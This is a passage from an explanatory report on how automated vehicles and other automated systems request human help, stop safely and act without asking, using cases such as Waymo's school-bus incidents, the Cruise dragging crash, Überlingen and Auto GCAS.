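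In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will also look for the causes of the later incidents, and that Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. NTSB is also investigating and has added another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

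Investigators don't yet know how many of the later incidents were caused by software and how many by agents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but violations may still have occurred. The first known incident in the recall report, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, did not lead to a citation.

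### When one answer is not enough

A stationary car should need much stronger evidence to pass a possible school bus than to keep waiting. Let p be the probability that the bus's signals are active, W the cost of waiting unnecessarily, and H the cost of wrongly passing the bus. Driving on has the lower expected cost only if pH < (1 − p)W, which means

p < W/(W + H).

If wrongly passing the bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should pass only if the probability that it should wait is below about 0.1%.

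Now suppose the car's sensors leave it at 50%, and an agent gives the right answer 99% of the time. A "No" from the agent reduces the probability to

0.5 × 0.01/(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1%.

That is still ten times too high, so the car should stay where it is, even though the agent is very reliable. A second "No" from another agent would lower the probability to 0.01%, which is low enough, but only if the two agents err independently. If both look at the same blurred image, the second answer lowers the probability by much less than the formula gives.

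A second opinion takes another agent's time, so a company can't get one for every request. It can reserve them for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone, and even then check only the answer that would be dangerous if wrong. For example, a car that asks whether a vehicle is a school bus can accept "Yes" from one agent, because a mistaken "Yes" causes only a short delay, and ask a second agent to confirm a "No".

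Even rare mistakes add up across a fleet. In the staffing example where each car makes one request an hour, the agents answer 3,000 requests an hour. If they get one in 1,000 wrong, they make three mistakes an hour, or 72 a day. Most would be harmless, such as approving an unnecessarily long detour, but a company needs to know which questions lead to harmful ones. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction, samples them for quality checks and, after a mistake, immediately removes the agent's certification until the agent has retrained. Retraining makes sense if the agent was careless, but if the car's question or images were misleading, the next agent may well make the same mistake.

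### What the agent needs to know

NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin case doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". But the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?", didn't mention that the car had already stopped for the bus and would drive past it if the agent said no. Agents who know what the car will do if they say no have a reason to check more carefully.

The agent also needs a few seconds of video, because a flashing lamp can be dark in any single image. One randomly timed image has an even chance of missing a lamp that is lit half the time, while two seconds of video will usually show several flashes. Each image should show how old it is, since a gap that was clear four seconds ago may have a cyclist in it now. Zoox gives its agents much of this information, including what the ADS sees and hears and what it plans to do next.

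Showing the agent what the car is uncertain about would also help. If the car has recognised a school bus and is uncertain only about its lights, the screen can zoom in on the lights and the stop arms. But an agent who sees the car's guess first may simply agree with it. When a wrong answer would be dangerous, the agent could answer before seeing the guess, and the car could stay put if the two answers differ.

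The choice of answers also matters, because an agent who can only answer "Yes" or "No" has to guess when the picture is unclear. A third option, "I can't tell", would let the agent pass the question to a more experienced colleague while the car waits. Waymo already has a more experienced American team that deals with collisions and the police.

The agent's screen should also show local traffic law. Markey's staff argue that agents should hold a US licence because road rules vary from place to place. But the rules also vary between American states, and an agent in Michigan may be helping a car in Texas. A one-line note of the rule for that road would help an agent in the US or abroad.

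Agents need time to read what a car sends. In the example with 3,000 requests an hour, 10 extra seconds on each would keep another eight agents busy. For a simple check, such as whether a passenger has left a bag behind, the car can therefore send one picture and a short question. If it has stopped for what may be a school bus, it can send much more, because it can stay where it is while an agent reads it.

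## What should the machine do when nobody answers?

If neither the person in the car nor a remote agent responds in time, the car has to end the drive itself. It does this with what engineers call a fallback manoeuvre, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The remaining danger depends on where the car stops, which of its systems still work and who is nearby.

### Where to stop

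The term "minimal risk" is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe it as the least risky state available in the situation, which may still be unsafe. UN Regulation 185 uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that simply stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, though it may end up somewhere safe by chance.

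The usual first choice is to continue to a safe place such as a lay-by, the second is to pull over onto the shoulder, and the last is to stop in the lane. But the best choice depends on what has failed, because the safer options require more of the car's systems to work. The car may have to drive for several minutes to reach a lay-by and change lanes to reach the shoulder, while stopping in the lane may take little more than working brakes.

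| What has gone wrong | What the car can still do | Usually the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback user doesn't respond | Everything | Drive to an exit or a lay-by |
| One of two power supplies has failed | Everything, but without a spare | Slow down and use the shoulder |
| The sensors facing the shoulder have failed | Brake and follow the lane | Stop in the lane with hazard lights on |
| The steering has failed completely | Brake | Brake in the lane |
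| Somebody may be under the car after a collision | Possibly everything | Stay put |

Every row has exceptions. For example, a fallback user who doesn't respond may be unconscious, and driving to a lay-by 15 minutes away would delay the ambulance.

Traffic behind can also change the answer. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use a motorway lane, and it takes ten minutes to remove a stationary car. About 200 vehicles will have to avoid it. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, the total risk is about 2%. If the risk on the shoulder is a twentieth of that, or 0.1%, pulling over is worthwhile as long as the manoeuvre itself has less than a 1.9% chance of causing a crash. With only 60 vehicles an hour, that limit drops to about 0.1%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a car that can't see the shoulder has a better case for stopping in its lane when the road is quiet. (A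 quiet road also makes the lane change less dangerous, so the case is weaker than the arithmetic suggests.)

How soon somebody removes a stopped car matters as much as where it stopped. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work in which the acceptability of such stops depends on how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves them. A stopped car can also hold up other traffic, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout.

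When an automated car is stopping only because nobody has answered, there is no reason to brake hard, and doing so can endanger the driver behind. For example, if both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, the driver behind might be following by two seconds, or 72 m, respond after 1.5 seconds and brake at 6 m/s². That driver needs 163 m to stop. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 82 m, which leaves the follower only 154 m, and the cars collide. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the follower never gets closer than about 59 m.

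Software that accounts for traffic behind the vehicle can also make mistakes. In August 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to a copy of the recall record, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

Once the car has stopped, somebody has to decide when it may move again. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for such stops, from flash ice to violent passengers, and argue that the right next step depends on the reason. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. The rules don't specify what to do about a partial failure, such as a car that still drives normally but has lost its spare power supply. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a British government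 paper for the October 2026 meeting of a UN working group lists duties after the stop among the open questions.

### What has to keep working

A factory robot can often respond to a fault by stopping where it is. Engineers call a system fail-safe if shutting it down leaves it in a safe state, and fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance. A car at 130 km/h can't just shut down, because it takes 9 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² and someone or something has to steer it the whole time. In a Level 2 car, the driver can do this. A car that can't rely on a driver needs a second way to brake and steer, a second power supply, and a second computer that can control a stop.

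These duplicates help only if they are separate. Two brake actuators on one power supply both stop working when that supply fails. One remedy is a brake that applies itself when it loses power. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes such a design for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, since some power failures make it impossible to continue driving safely. This design would suit a slow shuttle better than a car on a motorway, where sudden full braking endangers the traffic behind.

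A spare also keeps the machine safe for only a limited time. Suppose a car has two steering motors, and each fails independently once in 10,000 hours. On average, one of the two fails every 5,000 hours. If the car then needs one minute to reach the shoulder, the chance that the other motor fails in that minute is 1 in 600,000. The car will therefore lose its steering completely about once in 5,000 × 600,000 = 3 billion hours. If it instead keeps driving for ten hours after the first failure, it will lose its steering about once in 5 million hours.

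Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is rarer than one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The one-minute stop meets that standard if the two motors fail independently. But if one motor failure in 100 has a cause that disables both at once, such as water in a shared connector, the car loses its steering once every 500,000 hours, 6,000 times as often as first calculated. Engineers gain much more by removing shared causes than by adding a third motor.

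Sensing is harder to duplicate, because fog or a low sun can affect several sensors at once. If the main computer fails, a backup computer can follow the last safe stopping path it received. But a car stopping from 130 km/h would drive the final metres of that path using information 9 seconds old, so it needs at least enough working sensors to detect anything that has entered the path since then.

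### A simple controller behind a complex one

A duplicate computer doesn't help when the software running on both makes a bad plan. Engineers can instead let a simpler controller overrule a complex one while the vehicle is moving, an approach called runtime assurance. A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, whose parts Hobbs and colleagues describe as follows.

- The primary controller does the normal driving. It can be a neural network that nobody is able to verify fully.
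- The backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking in the lane.
- A monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit.
- The decision logic passes on the primary controller's command or switches to the backup.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit the wall yet but which no controller can keep from hitting it. The monitor therefore has to keep the car inside a smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can still avoid the wall. At every time step, it predicts the state the primary controller's command will lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

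For a car that is holding its speed as it approaches a stationary obstacle, the command may go ahead only if

d − vT ≥ vτ + v²/2b + m

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, T the length of a time step, τ the delay before the backup's brakes take effect, b its braking rate and m a safety buffer. The left-hand side is the distance that will remain after one more step. The right-hand side is the distance the backup then needs to stop.

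Take the car from the first example, which detects an obstacle 250 m ahead at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). With T = 0.1 s, τ = 0.3 s, b = 4 m/s² and no buffer, it has to switch at

36.1 × 0.1 + 36.1 × 0.3 + 36.1²/8 = 3.6 + 10.8 + 163 = 177 m.

It reaches that point 2.0 seconds after detecting the obstacle. If it alerted its fallback user immediately, the backup would start to brake before the average person responded at 2.7 seconds. If the primary controller commanded an acceleration of 3 m/s² for one step, the monitor would have to reject the command at 180 m, because the car would end the step slightly closer and faster. Each 10 m of buffer makes the switch happen 0.28 seconds earlier.

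Whether the person gets a chance to act depends largely on the assumed braking rate. At 8 m/s², the car can wait for the person until it is 96 m from the obstacle, 4.3 seconds after detecting it, and many people could take over before then. But if the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², a car that waited that long would hit the obstacle at 92 km/h. A designer who wants to give people more time therefore needs good evidence about the road surface, or has to accept more risk.

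The safe set is a short formula for braking in a straight line, but it is much harder to calculate for a car that might brake, swerve or do both among moving traffic. Engineers can work out cautious switching conditions beforehand or check each case while the vehicle is running. Working them out beforehand saves computing time but makes the backup intervene when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off.

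Checking each plan at runtime, before relying on it, also removes the need to verify the backup controller beforehand, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. When the backup can't produce a new safe plan in time, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed the check. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

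The decision logic also needs a rule for switching back to the primary controller. Without one, the backup might brake for a tenth of a second, bring the car just inside the safe set, and return control to the primary controller, which immediately accelerates again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes keeping the backup in control for a minimum time, long enough for the vehicle to stabilize.

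The guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate. The monitor can't switch in time for an obstacle that the sensors miss, which is the silent failure described earlier. The example also counts the car as safe once it has stopped, because the formula accounts for an obstacle in front but not for a lorry behind. A designer can add a limit for the lorry, but sometimes no command satisfies both limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent limit first, as a human pilot would, even if that means breaking another.

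### Leaving room beforehand

By the time the switch acts, the car has used up nearly all its room. It can keep more in reserve by following at a greater distance or driving more slowly before anything goes wrong. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, gives a formula for the smallest safe gap to the car in front. In the notation used here, the version that Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, analyse is

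d_min = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time before the rear car starts to brake. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B, the hardest it can. If the front "car" is a stationary obstacle and the rear car isn't accelerating, the formula reduces to vᵣρ + vᵣ²/2b, the stopping distance in the switching condition.

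Engineers normally set ρ to the machine's own response time. If the car waits for a person to brake, ρ must be the person's takeover time. The table compares the two values of ρ for cars travelling at equal speeds, with a = 0, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Speed of both cars | Gap if the machine brakes after 0.5 s | Gap if a person brakes after 2.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 35 m | 79 m |
| 90 km/h | 52 m | 107 m |
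| 130 km/h | 100 m | 179 m |

At 130 km/h, a gap of 179 m is about five seconds of driving, and other drivers would soon fill it on a busy motorway. Slowing to 90 km/h reduces the gap the car needs by 72 m. Slowing that much at a gentle 1 m/s² takes 11 seconds. That is too long once the car in front is braking, so the car has to start slowing when it first detects fog or suspects a fault.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof that cars can stop without colliding if they keep this distance and respond as the model requires. The proof assumes that the rear car knows the gap and both speeds, that its own brakes achieve at least b, and that the front car can't slow down faster than B. It doesn't cover a front car that stops dead because a boulder has fallen in front of it, a driver who cuts in too closely, or a front car that swerves away to reveal a much slower one.

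Koopman and colleagues object that a real car often can't know b and B. Its own brakes may be hot or wet, and the car in front may have better tyres than average. Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill road, and tyres have less grip left for braking in a bend. Braking can differ even between two cars on the same road, if the front one is on a cleared track through snow and the rear one is on ice to the side.

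Cautious assumptions would solve this, but the car might have to keep a very long gap. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 90 km/h for different braking abilities, with a response time of half a second. The gap is 41 m when the rear car can brake at 0.6 g and the front car at up to 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). It rises to 727 m when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. Nobody would accept a car that always kept 727 m. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions the car is designed for into many small sets, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and calculating the worst case for each. That is more practical, but the car then has to recognise which set it is in, and the proof doesn't cover that judgement.

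They also found a gap in the mathematics. The original formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision on the way. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is doing 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². With a half-second response and no acceleration, the formula allows a gap of

15 + 56.3 − 66.7 = 4.6 m.

But the rear car gains more than 5 m during its response time alone, so it hits the front car before it starts braking. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for such cases. Intel, which was using RSS in its test cars with Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of the three, so the objections came from people who wanted the model to succeed.

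A more basic limit is that RSS is meant to keep a car from causing accidents, not from being in them, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains. RSS makes the rear car responsible for the gap, so a car that stops in a motorway lane can follow the formula and still be hit from behind.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, hit her and stopped, then tried to reach a safer place and dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

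Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of the crash, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the timelines from both.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 s | The robotaxi starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −7.7 s | It predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
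| −2.0 s | The robotaxi loses track of her, and later recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She lands in its lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | It starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins, because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect |
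| 5.8 s | The software responds to the mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 m further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. A human driver probably couldn't have reacted that fast. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That seems to conflict with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the robotaxi's last chance to brake. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's path.

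After an impact, Cruise's software chose whether to stay put or pull over based on where the car had been hit, who else was involved and how severe the crash seemed, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). When a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, the software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it was. Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was on the road, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

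The pedestrian's legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software detected them briefly but didn't identify or track them. But better recognition of pedestrians might not have prevented the pull-over. Exponent found that the software treated every collision with something other than a vehicle as a collision with a pedestrian, so the intermittent recognition made no difference at this stage. The car was therefore designed to drive on after some collisions with what might have been a person.

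Exponent acknowledges that a driver who had felt the impact would have stopped to investigate. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could have told a stationary car to stay put, but by then the robotaxi was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. On a street with a 40 km/h limit, a short wait in the lane would probably have added little risk of being hit from behind. Pulling over is usually the better choice on a motorway, but the car applied much the same preference on a street where pulling over had little benefit and could do severe harm.

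A check on the car's own movement limited the harm. It detected a difference between the wheel speeds, which showed that something was wrong. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m. The final stop was still harmful because it left a rear wheel resting on at least one of her legs. Rescuers asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

Neither external review covered safety engineering practices. Quinn Emanuel concentrated on what Cruise told regulators, and found that company leaders had not pointed out the dragging in their first meetings, although more than 100 employees knew about it. Its clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted at Stanford CIS that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reviews present the facts as favourably as possible for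 Cruise. On that assumption, their admissions about the software are more convincing than their claims about what was unavoidable.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower rate, so the crash suggests that the higher rate is closer to the truth.

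Cruise says the updated software would have kept the car where it was. Koopman proposes a general rule that a car must not move again until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it. The rule would have prevented the dragging if the software had detected its own uncertainty. However, a car stopped on a level crossing with a train coming may have to move before it has located everyone.

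## When should the machine act without asking?

A car sometimes has time to ask for help and to stop if nobody answers, but in some emergencies asking would use up the only seconds in which anyone could act. Engineers have built systems that act without asking in fighter aircraft, airliners, cars and missile batteries. The record of these systems suggests that a machine should act by itself when a person could hardly respond in time, the machine recognises the hazard reliably, and a mistaken action would do little harm.

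### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

A fighter pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground while concentrating on a target, after losing track of which way is up, or after blacking out in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large reduction in these crashes would require a system that also takes control.

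The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* describes how the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts without asking, using a monitor and an avoidance controller. The system is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the primary controller.

1. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now.
2. It compares this path with ground elevations in an on-board database.
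3. If a collision is highly likely, the avoidance controller rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

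To avoid interrupting, the system waits until the last moment. Suppose an F-16 is diving at an angle γ of 30 degrees and a speed v of 250 m/s, with its wings level. The height it loses while pulling up is

h = v²(1 − cos γ)/a

where a is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. Gravity uses up about 1 g of a 5 g pull, which leaves 4 g, or 39.2 m/s². The aircraft therefore loses 250² × 0.134/39.2 = 214 m. It is descending at 125 m/s, so without a safety margin the system could wait until the aircraft was 1.7 seconds from the ground.

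A test pilot told Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had pointed to 1.5 seconds. If a pilot needs that long to react, a warning has to come at about 400 m, nearly 190 m above the automatic pull-up. The delay also gives the system evidence about the pilot's condition, because a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would have pulled up by then.

Pilots accepted this reasoning sooner than their commanders did, according to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*. They told NASA's Mark Skoog that anyone with only a split second left had obviously misunderstood the situation and should be taken "out of the loop". The system usually needs control for a second or less.

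Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. That record is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 pull-ups. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Such counts depend on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, but this judgement is fairly safe because the system waits until the last moment to act.

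Airliners have managed without automatic pull-ups. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* credits warnings alone with nearly eliminating these crashes at large airlines, and Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans to adopt the technology. An airliner usually approaches the ground much more slowly than a diving fighter, so its two pilots have time to respond.

### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

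Airliners also carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft by radio. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". According to training criteria published by SKYbrary, this instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

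TCAS normally leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots. Its calculations assume that they respond within 5 seconds and accelerate at a quarter of g until they are climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If t is the time left and r the response time, both in seconds, the aircraft changes height by

25(t − r) − 39 feet.

With 15 seconds left, a pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond moves the aircraft 211 feet (64 m), while one who takes 10 seconds moves it only 86 feet. Both figures subtract 39 feet because the manoeuvre starts gradually. A trained pilot at the controls can usually respond in time, but both crews have to follow their instructions.

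### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The BFU, Germany's accident investigator, reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by phone |
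| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend; TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
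| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main phone lines. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus on another frequency, and he noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

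The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a command to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Following the controller was understandable, because their airline's manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The crew also couldn't practise with TCAS in a simulator, because the simulators did not have it. The controller then told them the other aircraft was ahead on their right, but it was coming from the left.

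Either instruction to the Tupolev crew could have worked if the Boeing had not been descending. But the controller could not see the TCAS instructions to the crews, and TCAS does not factor in controllers' instructions, as *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains. With 36 seconds left, the formula gives a height change of 736 feet for each aircraft, so they would have passed about 1,470 feet apart if both crews had followed TCAS. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the gap would still have been 736 feet. But its crew descended, which cancelled out the Boeing crew's correct response.

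Three months later, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Guidance from the airline association IATA now requires crews to follow TCAS instructions immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. BFU also wanted controllers to receive these instructions automatically, because the Boeing crew's radio report came 23 seconds after the instruction and was lost.

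Before the accident, engineers had developed a software modification that could reverse both crews' instructions if one crew went the wrong way. In a simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, this would have separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing crew obeyed the reversal. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists flaws in the old reversal logic among the reasons for the version 7.1 update. Another was that pilots had unintentionally done the opposite of what the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" required. The new version became mandatory in Europe in December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

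Even under clearer rules, some pilots followed controllers instead of TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that in June 2011 the crew of a business jet over Switzerland obeyed a controller's instruction to descend despite a contradictory TCAS warning, and that Swiss investigators found a high risk of collision with an Airbus A319. Pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS assumes, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*.

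Airbus has therefore connected TCAS to the autopilot, which can fly the manoeuvre. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, a paper from the pilots' federation IFALPA, says that this avoids overreactions and responses in the wrong direction. Pilots can still fly the manoeuvre by hand. The connection might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen, because the Tupolev crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch as they started to descend. To prevent that collision, the system would have had to overrule pilots who were already flying by hand.

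### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't braked. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that warned and also braked did so 50% less often. Automatic braking therefore seems to prevent many crashes that a warning alone does not, even when the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

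AEB can also brake when nothing is in the way. Lorry drivers have reported false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The US road-safety regulator has been investigating some Freightliner lorries since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the lorries stopped in a traffic lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes another case, in which false braking made a lorry jackknife on a snowy Michigan highway. Land Line belongs to the trucking trade, whose drivers largely oppose a mandate. Complaints also don't show how often lorries brake falsely per mile.

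At high speed, automatic emergency braking (AEB) has to start while the driver can still steer around the obstacle if the car is to stop in time. A car that brakes at b from speed v must start at least v/(2b) seconds before it would otherwise reach a stationary obstacle. At 100 km/h and 8 m/s², that is 1.7 seconds. A driver who only needs to move 2 m sideways, at 5 m/s², can do it in √(2 × 2/5) = 0.9 seconds. So the car has to brake about 0.8 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer, and it may interrupt a driver who was about to do so. At 50 km/h, braking and steering take almost the same time.

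This helps explain the dispute over Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB). The rule, issued in May 2024, requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. New cars must also brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

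The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025. It calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and expects cars that meet it to brake unpredictably, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The steering calculation gives this objection some support, but doesn't show how often drivers wait that long to swerve.

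NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026, announces only a proposal, despite its title. The proposal would move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The old dates stand until NHTSA adopts it. NHTSA says that cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests, and it is asking for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially confusing because the government is speeding up the deployment of automated cars, which rely on automatic braking.

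Most American buyers will get some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB) with or without the rule. By the end of 2023, the 20 carmakers that had voluntarily committed to it were fitting it to at least 95% of their vehicles. The rule would mainly set how well it has to work.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

A mistaken missile launch is much worse than mistaken braking. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews defending troops against ballistic missiles had little time to decide whether to fire. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

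The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A person decided to fire, but the crew had little basis for disagreeing with the symbol on their screen. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

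An official review published in 2005 by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited an attack by many missiles at once, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. A system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would make about four such errors over that many flights. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

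### When acting is better than asking

The four systems differ in how long a person has and in how much harm a mistake does.

| System | Time left for a person | Likely result of a mistaken action |
|---|---|---|
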